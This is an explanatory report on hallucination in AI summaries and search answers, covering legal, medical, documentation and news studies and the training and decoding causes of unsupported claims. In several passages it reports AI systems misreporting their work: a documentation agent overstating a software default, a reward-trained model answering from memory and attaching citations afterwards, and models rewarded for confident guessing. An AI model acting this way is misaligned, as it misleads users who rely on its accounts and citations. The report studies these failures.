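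| Choi and colleagues | Exam questions, sometimes with statutes | 14.8% of statute mentions and 66.9% of precedent mentions hallucinated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Legal questions and search tools | At least one error of any kind in 89% or more of each system's attempts |

These numbers can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. In the drafting experiment, a citation counts as wrong only if the case doesn't exist or has a different name, so a real case with a wrong page number passes. The 89% covers 27 kinds of error, including faulty reasoning and misused search tools. None of the rates in the table estimates how often a current model adds an invented citation to a summary of a judgment.

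In the bar exam study, each model answered the same questions with and without the relevant statutes, which gives some idea of how much a source helps. Adding the statutes to a prompt that already contained sample answers lowered the share of hallucinated mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for OpenAI's o3, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. The models still had to recall precedents, so these results may understate the benefit of supplying every authority.

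## Misattributed claims and dropped qualifications

A summary can get every name, number and citation right and still misreport its source. Suppose both old and new pumps are leaking at a factory, and an inspection report contains this sentence:

> The manufacturer told the inspector that worn seals probably caused the leaks in the older pumps.

Each version below changes one thing about the claim:

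| What changes | Generated text |
|---|---|
| Who makes the claim | "The inspector told the manufacturer that worn seals probably caused the leaks in the older pumps." |
| How firmly | "The manufacturer told the inspector that worn seals caused the leaks in the older pumps." |
| Which cases it covers | "The manufacturer told the inspector that worn seals probably caused the leaks." |

Swapping the manufacturer and the inspector produces a *misattributed claim*, a claim credited to a person, party, court or document that did not make it. "Probably" and "in the older pumps" are *qualifications*, words that limit how certain a claim is or which cases it covers. A factory manager who reads the version without "in the older pumps" might replace the seals in new pumps that are leaking for another reason.

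A search for words that don't appear in the report misses all three errors, because every word in the three versions comes from the report. A search for report words missing from the summary would catch the dropped "probably", but it would also flag everything a summary is supposed to leave out. Neither search would catch the swapped speakers, because that version uses exactly the same words as the report.

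Looking for contradictions doesn't help much either. The report doesn't rule out that worn seals caused all the leaks, or that the inspector said so too, so an entailment model should label all three versions neutral even though they are intrinsic errors.

### The wrong speaker

People in a conversation use "I" and "you", and a summary has to turn these into named speakers. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that result. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators checked each summary for ten types of error.

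Speaker misattribution means crediting a remark to the wrong speaker. In the researchers' demonstration, the assistant reads out a recipe and the person replies, "Sounds very yummy." A summary that says the assistant found the recipe yummy makes this error. About 24% of the real summaries either named the wrong speaker or put parts of the conversation in the wrong order. These conversations had only two speakers, so mix-ups like these would probably be more common in summaries of a meeting with eight people.

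A summary can also drop the speaker and report a statement as fact. Ramnath and colleagues call this *viewpoint distortion* and found it in 20.8% of the summaries. It often occurred at the start, where the person had explained why they were asking. In the recipe conversation, the assistant says it is looking for a recipe online, and a summary states that it began looking, though the conversation doesn't show whether it did.

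The researchers don't classify viewpoint distortion as a hallucination, because they consider it acceptable when little is at stake. It matters more in a bank's record of a phone call, for example. If a customer says, "I never received the card," the call supports "The customer reported never receiving the card." An employee who reads "The customer never received the card" might treat a disputed point as settled.

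The researchers also tested whether language models could find these errors. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Statement reported as fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
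| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

"Changed meaning" covers exaggerations, questions reported as statements, and simple substitutions such as "tofu" for "mushroom". All four judge models performed close to chance on this category. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the annotators, who marked fairly strictly, flagged changes that the models did not.

### A rejected argument reported as a ruling

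Summaries of court judgments are prone to misattribution because judgments describe arguments that the court then rejects. Suppose the Harlow judgment also contains this passage: "Harlow argued that the two-year limit began only when the second pump failed. That argument is wrong." A summary reads, "The court held that the two-year limit began only when the second pump failed." Almost all of the summary's words come from the judgment, but a lawyer who relied on it would be citing the case for an argument the court rejected.

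The words that identify the speaker can be far from the claim. A judge may write "Harlow's case is as follows" and then set out the argument for three pages without mentioning Harlow again. A checker who reads only the passage most similar to the summary may find a perfect match and miss both the attribution to Harlow and the judge's rejection of the argument.

Appeal judgments also include the lower court's reasoning. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of how language models handle Korean judicial work, includes a Supreme Court case about a mortgage contract. The Supreme Court held that the contract was void because one party lacked the mental capacity to make it, rejected the appeal court's reasoning, and sent the case back. A false summary in the test describes the Supreme Court as upholding that reasoning and reduces mental capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold.

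A Korean model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted this summary as true but did not write it. An annotator prepared the false statements for the test, and the models only had to judge whether each statement was true. The case therefore illustrates a failure to detect an error, but it is weak evidence even of that, because A.X 3.1 Light scored only 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1 on statements with planted hallucinations. If half the statements were true, a model could score about the same by giving one answer to every question. GPT-5.4, the best model in the test, scored 0.933.

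GPT-4o accepted a different false summary of the same case. It included the opinion that treating the contract as voidable, meaning valid until someone cancels it, would be more balanced than treating it as void from the start. The researchers classed this as overstepping the role of a judge's assistant. It could also mislead readers, who would expect a legal opinion in a summary of a judgment to be the court's.

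### A real citation that does not support the sentence

A citation is also an attribution, because it implies that the cited document supports the sentence. A reader can find out whether a case exists by looking it up, but has to read it to check whether it supports the sentence.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example from a deposition, a transcript of sworn testimony taken before a trial. The summary states that a life insurance policy was valued at $10 million and cites the testimony. The deposition supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance. The researchers' checking tool rated the citation "insufficient", but also "accurate" and "covered". A lawyer who searched the transcript for "$10 million" would find it and might not check whether the policy was for life insurance.

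An answer is *misgrounded* if it cites a real source that doesn't support it. Legal research tools are prone to this error even though they retrieve documents before answering. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters when legal research companies were advertising that their products avoided or eliminated hallucinations. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those figures combine incorrect answers with misgrounded ones, so they don't show how often a citation failed to support its sentence.

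Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of *warrant*. An authority, such as a statute or a court decision, warrants a claim if it entitles someone to make that claim in a particular situation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A legal claim is reliable only if an authority warrants it. A plausible claim with a real citation may still lack warrant.
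2. To warrant a claim, the authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the situation, be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it.
3. Common tests check only some of these conditions, so a wrong answer with a real and relevant citation can pass.
4. Evaluators should therefore check every claim that could affect what a user does against its authority, in light of the user's situation.

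In one example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system answers yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases. The next part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the cited deadline doesn't apply to this person. Someone who believed the answer might give up on day 40, with 20 days left to appeal.

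Taranukhin and Shwartz consider five objections. The hardest to answer is that existing legal tests already measure the important parts of warrant, so the extra work might not change anyone's view of a system. They reply that those tests don't require evaluators to record the jurisdiction, date and legal status for every claim. Their reply shows that the tests are less detailed, but not that the missing details would change the results.

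The researchers' small trial can't settle the question, because it used six prompts designed to expose the gap and 18 answers they wrote themselves. They acknowledge that their case would be weaker if warrant checks rarely changed the outcome, and propose testing the checks on answers from real systems. They estimate that a full test with 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

Only part of this standard applies to a summary of one document. A faithful summary of a 1990 judgment may describe law that has since changed, so a reader who wants current advice needs more than the summary. But a summary that presents a dissenting judge's opinion as the court's ruling misreports its source, because the judgment itself shows which opinion is the court's.

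### Conditions missing from software documentation

Helm is a tool for installing and updating software on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. In Helm 4, new installations use a method called Server-Side Apply by default. Software installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method, even after an upgrade, unless the user switches. An AI agent updating Helm's documentation wrote that Helm 4 uses Server-Side Apply by default for both installations and upgrades.

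*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in a test of how well agents maintain software documentation. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained the exception later in the same update, but someone who read only the opening would still expect the wrong default. Readers can therefore miss a qualification even when the document includes it.

The researchers audited 1,267 documentation updates by AI agents. They found fabricated content, such as an invented command option, in 6.1% of the updates and technical inaccuracies in 36.6%. They used "fabricated" for features that don't exist and "inaccurate" for false descriptions of real ones, so they classed the Helm error as an inaccuracy. They acknowledge that the boundary is unclear and that the Helm error could also be called a hallucination. If the software's code is treated as the source, both kinds of error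 are hallucinations, because the code supports neither.

The 36.6% includes other false descriptions of how a feature works, so it isn't a rate of dropped qualifications alone. In many cases, the agent had described behaviour that holds only under narrow conditions as if it were general. The researchers also examined the record of each agent's work. In 26.3% of submissions, the agent had found relevant evidence but misread it or drew too broad a rule from it.

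Searching the code for "Server-Side Apply" doesn't expose the error, because the feature is real and is the default in some cases. The checker has to find the condition that decides which cases those are, and it may be in another file. (Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents.)

### From a study's participants to everyone

A summary can also drop the limits of a scientific finding. Suppose a paper reports, "The drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men with diabetes," and a summary reads, "The drug lowers blood pressure." The summary leaves out who took the drug, so a reader may assume that the drug works for women or for people without diabetes.

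Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often summaries broaden findings in this way. They looked for three kinds of wording:

- A *generic* statement describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective", when the study described a specific group.
- A *present-tense* statement turns what happened in a study into something that happens now, as when "lowered" becomes "lowers".
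- An *action-guiding* statement turns a finding into advice. "Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from this therapy" becomes "Doctors should recommend this therapy."

The researchers compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They also varied the prompt, either simply asking for a summary, telling the model to work step by step, or telling it to avoid inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the 100 original abstracts did.

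| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in three of these four models. Someone who adds "avoid inaccuracies" to a prompt may therefore get a less careful summary, at least from models of that period. More random sampling also made broad conclusions more likely.

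Human experts did better at the same task. Their summaries of medical research in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. When models summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted forms of wording and did not judge whether the broader wording was justified. A summary that reads "In this trial of 40 men, the drug lowers blood pressure" uses the present tense but still makes the limit clear, so some of the summaries they counted probably contained no unsupported claim. Changes from a specific group to a whole category are better evidence of a dropped qualification, and they found that these were the most frequent.

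### How often cited pages support an AI answer

These errors reach a very large audience through Google's AI Overviews, generated answers that appear above many search results and cite web pages as sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They split the overviews into short claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compare 98,020 of the claims with the cited pages.

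The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine:

- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the information. One overview stated that a certain website sold tickets to the Coachella festival, but none of its sources named that website.
- At least one cited page contradicted 2.7%. An overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering lunar orbit.
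- The cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

Grok's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled claims, but the researchers couldn't check cited pages on social media and video sites, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and similar pages may also have changed between the search and the check.

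The method may also have missed some changes in what a claim covers. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars ceremony was scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. One of its sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another mentioned an average length of three and a half hours. A reader could estimate a similar finish from these pages, but they don't show that it was scheduled. The researchers labelled the claim "vague", a label that counted as supported.

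The method could also miss wrong attributions, because the researchers wanted each extracted claim to state a fact about the world without commenting on the source. If an overview wrongly credited a true statement to NASA, checking the statement alone would not reveal the error.

The AI company Oumi tested overviews with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and found that the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims, a much lower share than in the study by Xu and colleagues. More than half of the searches in that study were about sports, so the choice of questions may explain some of the difference.

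In Oumi's research, readers could not verify 56% of the correct answers in Google's AI Overviews from the linked pages, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The share was 37% with an earlier Google model, which answered fewer questions correctly. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". If the figures are right, the answers became more accurate while their citations became less reliable.

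In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 chatbot answers to questions about the news and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 11% for AI Overviews. The journalists rated whole answers, and a sourcing problem could be the lack of any source. They also tested free versions of the chatbots from mid-2025 and, where possible, asked for a particular broadcaster's material in their prompts.

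When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini cited Radio France and quoted a segment that described the gesture as very explicit. Gemini did not mention that the segment was satire. It also slightly altered the quotation and linked to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*. Even with the correct quotation and link, the answer would have made a comedian's joke look like Radio France's reporting.

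## How unsupported content enters the text

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then adds one of the more likely ones. No step compares the finished sentence with the source.

### How a habit can beat the source

The probability of the next token *t* depends on the source *S* and the text so far:

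p(*t* | *S*, text so far)

These probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model until it predicts a very large number of existing texts well. They therefore reflect what usually comes next in similar texts, as well as what the source contains.

Suppose the heading of the Harlow judgment names the County Court, and a model has written "On 4 March 2025 the". The probabilities below are invented. For simplicity, each court's name counts as one token, and there are only three options for the next token.

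| Next words | Without the judgment | With the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| High Court | 70% | 50% |
| County Court | 1% | 40% |
| Court of Appeal | 29% | 10% |

The judgment makes "County Court" forty times as likely, but "High Court" was so much more likely to begin with that it remains the more probable output. A model could learn to favour "High Court" because higher courts publish more of their judgments. A system that always chooses the most likely token will name the wrong court every time. One that samples tokens according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do, will name the right court 40% of the time, so the error may disappear when a user asks again.

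A small chance of error in each detail also adds up over a summary. If a summary contains 50 details, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, only 36% of such summaries will be free of errors.

One remedy, context-aware decoding, changes the probabilities while the model is writing to favour words that the source made more likely. A simple version multiplies each probability in the last column by its ratio to the probability in the column before it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. "County Court" gets 0.40 × 40 = 16 and "High Court" gets 0.50 × 0.71 = 0.36, so rescaling gives "County Court" a probability of about 98%.

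Unsupported sentences can read as naturally as supported ones. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert made-up or contradictory sentences into summaries of book chapters. The summaries' perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model, fell slightly, from 18.52 to 18.26. The paper's formula for perplexity uses only the summary, so this doesn't show that a model given the chapter would assign the inserted sentences a high probability.

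### Training summaries that add facts

Developers often train a summariser on documents paired with human-written summaries. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this training rewards the model for giving a high probability to each word of the human summary, whether or not the document supports it. If the summary contains a year that the document lacks, the model can improve its score only by learning to supply years. Researchers call this mismatch between summary and document *reference divergence*. In the BBC collection, 76.9% of the journalists' summary sentences contained unsupported material.

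Reference divergence should mainly cause extrinsic errors, especially details of the kind that human writers add from their own knowledge. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* by changing the training data. Two senior medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital and found 286 unsupported details. The researchers made a second set with these details removed or replaced, trained one copy of Llama 2 on each set, and had both copies summarise the same 20 hospital notes.

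The copy trained on the original summaries made an average of 2.60 unsupported statements per summary, compared with 1.55 for the copy trained on cleaner summaries. Both omitted about the same number of key facts and wrote about the same number of words, so the second copy did not improve by writing less. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7, while contradictions rose from 3 to 4. These numbers are small, but they fit the prediction that cleaner training summaries mostly prevent additions.

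In one case, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for a patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day. The notes did not give that dose. The doctors who wrote the training summaries probably hadn't invented anything, because they could see each patient's full record, but the annotators compared each summary with only one section of that record.

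Cleaning made less difference to GPT-4, which saw five example summaries in its prompt. It averaged 0.70 unsupported statements with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference between original and cleaned examples marginal. Sample summaries in a prompt are still worth checking, since they might contain facts that their sources don't.

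Manual cleaning is slow; the annotators each needed 30 hours for the 100 summaries. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) describes an automatic filter that looks for names and similar details missing from the source. Dropping the sentences that contained those details lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN articles. On the BBC collection, dropping whole examples lowered it by only 3.3%. Such a filter can't catch additions made of ordinary words, such as "mild" before "pneumonia".

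Another option is to replace the human-written examples. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) found that models answering questions about products hallucinated less when trained on answers written by a language model than when trained on crowdworkers' answers.

### American courts in Indian judgments

A model trained on a specialised field can also insert material from that field into summaries where it doesn't belong. *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2023) tested LegLED, a summariser trained on more than 2,700 documents about lawsuits by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. LegLED put an American securities law into its summary of a UK judgment.

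In its summary of an Indian contempt case, LegLED wrote that the "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York" had found a judicial officer guilty. For another Indian case, it generated the name of a nonexistent "U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Madras", which combines a place from the source with a phrase from the model's training data.

The researchers compared LegLED with a version further trained on 7,030 Indian Supreme Court judgments and their summaries. They did the same for Legal-Pegasus, a summariser with the same American training. The table shows how many of the names and numbers in the summaries also appeared in the judgments.

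| Summariser | Names found in the judgment | Numbers found in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| LegLED | 72.0% | 81.9% |
| LegLED with Indian training | 82.8% | 97.7% |
| Legal-Pegasus | 84.3% | 94.8% |
| Legal-Pegasus with Indian training | 85.4% | 99.5% |

Deroy and colleagues saw no American courts or statutes in the retrained LegLED's summaries, but they did not count such errors and conclude only that these became much rarer. The figures for names are rough because the software that identifies them has trouble with Indian legal documents.

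Changing the training data changed the result, which is good evidence that the data caused the error. But the Indian judgments also gave LegLED thousands of extra examples of how to summarise, which may explain part of the improvement. American training also can't fully explain the error, because Legal-Pegasus had learned from the same documents and the researchers noticed the problem mainly in LegLED.

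Learned patterns of this kind lead to extrinsic errors such as invented courts and statutes. They may also cause some term substitutions, in which a model replaces a rare term with the one that usually appears in similar sentences. Further training probably replaces old patterns with new ones. For example, the retrained LegLED might put Indian courts into a Kenyan judgment, but the study did not test this.

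### Signs inside the model

Researchers have studied the internal computations of models to see how a learned pattern overrides a source. A mechanism called *attention* determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and a model has many attention heads that do this in parallel. Feed-forward layers between the attention steps store much of what the model learned in training.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes how attention heads that copy information from the source can lose it during generation, and how feed-forward layers can overwrite it with information learned in training. According to the paper, an earlier study confirmed both failures by intervening in models.

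It is less clear how often a model's memory overrides the source. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, writes that models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites one experiment in which models followed a fluent passage over their own memory 96% of the time. In another, even an irrelevant passage made models abandon a previously correct answer in over 60% of cases. The source had less influence when researchers made it incoherent by swapping names. A well-written judgment should therefore usually override a model's memory, though the risk that it won't is higher when one of its details looks out of place.

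*PRISM* (2026) found that attention was spread thinly across the input when the model relied on its memory and disregarded contrary evidence. This doesn't show whether the thin attention caused the error or only accompanied it.

Results from the attention-based detector tested by Hajji and colleagues are also inconclusive. On passages that contradict themselves, the detector scored 0.722 for one model when it measured attention to the input, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that measured attention only to the preceding token scored 0.709, so measuring attention to the input specifically added very little.

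These findings do not yet provide a reliable fix. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that a head that favours the source can switch to favouring memory when the conflict between them changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore work for one document but not for another.

### Right facts, wrong connections

The source itself can make a wrong detail more likely. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to give a higher probability to any token that has appeared in the prompt, even an irrelevant one. For example, if a data sheet gives 6 bar for valve KV-210 and 9 bar for KT-350, both pressures become more likely when the sheet is in the prompt. This includes the wrong value, 9 bar, in a sentence about KV-210.

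This explanation predicts intrinsic errors, such as moved details and swapped speakers, and suggests that context-aware decoding will help less with them. Suppose "6 bar" and "9 bar" each have a probability of 2% without the sheet, and that the sheet raises them to 60% and 35%. The calculation that almost eliminated "High Court" would still leave "9 bar" with about 25%, because the sheet raised the probability of both pressures.

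Deroy and colleagues found several wrong connections in their 2023 summaries:

- ChatGPT reported that four people had been found guilty of contempt and sentenced. They were the appellants' lawyers, and the judgment listed their names before the words "for the appellants".
- LegLED named the judge in another case as M. K. Ramaswami, apparently combining Judge V. Ramaswami with a lawyer called M. K. Ramamurthi.
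- Legal-Pegasus stated that a buyer had to obtain an export licence, then that the seller had to. The judgment gave the first as the ordinary rule and the second as an exception.

Some errors came from how the researchers divided the judgments, which were too long for the models. They split each judgment into chunks of up to 1,024 words, had the model summarise each chunk separately and joined the results. Many summaries contained a sentence that broke off and ran into the next one, mostly where two chunks met. The length limit on each partial summary may have cut these sentences short. A model summarising a later chunk also had no information about who the parties were if only the first chunk introduced them. Doubling the chunk size slightly lowered ChatGPT's scores.

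Researchers have reduced contextual entrainment by disabling certain attention heads, which is evidence that those heads contribute to it. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* reports that disabling one combination of heads reduced the influence of distracting facts and harmed correct answers less than a more specialised intervention did. The models in these experiments only completed short factual statements, so the paper did not test whether the same intervention would stop a model from confusing lawyers with appellants in a long judgment.

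### Errors that build on earlier text

The next token depends on the text so far, including any mistakes in it. If a summary has already named the High Court, the model is more likely to refer to "the High Court judge" two sentences later. The NASA system's answer about "BVI noise" also built on its own wrong expansion of the acronym.

Training may make the problem worse, because a model learning from a human-written summary always continues the human's text and gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. *Winning Big with Small Models* suggests that exposure bias may explain why a model trained on its own answers did so well, since those answers resemble the text it will later have to continue.

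If errors build on each other, faithfulness should decline as a summary goes on. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested this with four models and documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into small claims, and an entailment model scored how well the best-matching part of the source supported each one. The table gives average scores for each fifth of the summaries of Wikipedia articles.

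| Model and source length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The scores of Llama, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 fell towards the end, while Mistral's showed no steady decline. The summaries in the table grew with their sources, from about 200 words to as many as 2,000. When the researchers kept summaries between 100 and 200 words, the decline was similar for short and long sources. Summary length therefore seems to matter more than source length, at least for sources of up to 8,000 tokens. Much less is known about longer documents. *LongNovel* (2026), a test built from novels of up to 100,000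 tokens, describes the effect of increasing source length as largely unexplored.

The decline doesn't appear in human-written summaries of news articles, whose scores dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models attend more and more to their own text and less to the source. The evidence is a correlation in two models. Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about equal attention.

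The experiment also can't show that early errors caused the later ones. A model might run out of important facts and start padding. The scoring could also account for some of the later errors, because it compares each claim with one part of the source at a time, so a correct closing sentence that combines several parts may score badly. A direct test would be to correct an early mistake, let the model continue from there, and check whether the later mistakes disappear.

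The most effective remedy in the study was to summarise a document in chunks and then merge the partial summaries. This cut the gap between the last fifth of Llama's summaries and the average of the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0, on a scale of 100. The merging step matters because when Deroy and colleagues simply joined their partial summaries, they got broken sentences. A form of context-aware decoding raised the average of the first four fifths from about 0.74 to 0.80, but left the last fifth at 0.64.

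### Rewards for complete answers

After learning to predict text, most models go through further training that rewards good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual scoring encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, guessing would score higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

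The paper also argues that some errors come from the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid, and proves that

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is how often it misclassifies a text when used as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones, is usually tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training data, and the paper argues that it is normally small. A model that often misclassifies texts must therefore also produce errors.

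The paper's main application is to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This doesn't apply directly to summaries, because the source may state the person's birthday. The paper also defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so a true but unsupported addition would not count as one.

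The inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows any set of texts to count as errors, so that set could be all unsupported summaries. The inequality would then give a minimum error rate that depended on how well the model distinguished supported summaries from unsupported ones. But the proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, and collections like the BBC one would break that assumption. Co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same title.

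The argument about scoring applies to summaries if evaluators prefer those that look complete. Suppose a template asks for the judge's name and the judgment doesn't give it. If evaluators mark down an empty field but don't check a filled one, training will favour invented names. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models used as evaluators tend to prefer longer answers, even when these contain errors. These incentives should lead models to invent specific details, and perhaps also to drop words of caution such as "probably".

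*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested the effect of rewards directly by comparing three kinds of training. In the experiment, a small model was trained to search medical literature, write a summary of the evidence with citations, and then choose an answer to a medical question.

| Training | Correct answers | Claims with no citation or an unsupporting one |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
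| Examples, then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate and its evidence summaries less faithful. In the third version, a correct answer earned its main reward only if an entailment model classified every claim as following from a document cited for it. When Chen and colleagues removed this condition but kept a separate bonus for supported claims, the rate of bad claims rose to 12.8%.

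They also replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the third version but only 5 for the second, which had evidently been answering largely from memory and adding citations afterwards.

This is the strongest evidence that rewards can cause unsupported claims, but the task differs from ordinary summarisation because the model selected its own documents and was scored on an exam answer that it could sometimes produce from memory. The researchers warn that their entailment check may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats, so the 4.7% probably doesn't count every omitted caveat.

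Training can also reward a model for leaving a question unanswered. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), researchers made 10% of the training problems unanswerable. One model's refusal rate on a separate set of unanswerable maths problems rose from 1% to 81%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. Similar training might teach a summariser to write "not stated" in an empty field, though the experiment did not cover summaries.

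*Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that training on human preferences reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its overall effect on hallucination as still debated.

### Tracing one error to its cause

The same wrong words can have different causes. "High Court" could come from a tendency the model learned in training, from a precedent mentioned elsewhere in the judgment, or from an earlier sentence of the summary. Someone with access to the model can change one of these at a time and run the model again. If removing every mention of that court from the judgment doesn't stop the model from writing "High Court", the precedent was not needed to produce the error. If correcting the earlier sentence fixes the later one, the first mistake led to the second.

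The "£4.5m" in the summary of the *Szepietowski* case may have come from the number of clause 4.5 in a settlement. A similar test could help check this by renumbering the clause as 4.7 and generating the summary several times. If the amount changed to £4.7m, the original figure probably came from the clause number.

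## Classifying and counting errors by hand

To measure how often a system misreports its sources, people compare its summaries with the sources and mark the errors. Two careful readers may mark different errors in the same summary. Even when they mark the same ones, they can report very different error rates, because one may calculate the share of claims that contain errors and the other the share of summaries that do.

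### FRANK's seven types

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted errors in news summaries into seven types, which they illustrated with a short passage about vaccines. In the passage, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. To make the vaccine, scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, identify possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials. At the time of the passage, COVID-19 vaccine trials had started, but scientists thought a vaccine was unlikely to be ready that year.

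The last column of the table is an addition to the scheme. It shows whether the wrong material came from the source, following the 2020 test.

| Type | What is wrong | Example | Intrinsic or extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." | Extrinsic |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." | Intrinsic |
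| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or certainty | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." | Intrinsic |
| Coreference | A pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with no earlier mention of scientists | Unclear |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or a causal connection | Scientists "show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" | Intrinsic |
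| Out of article | Information that the article lacks | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." | Extrinsic |
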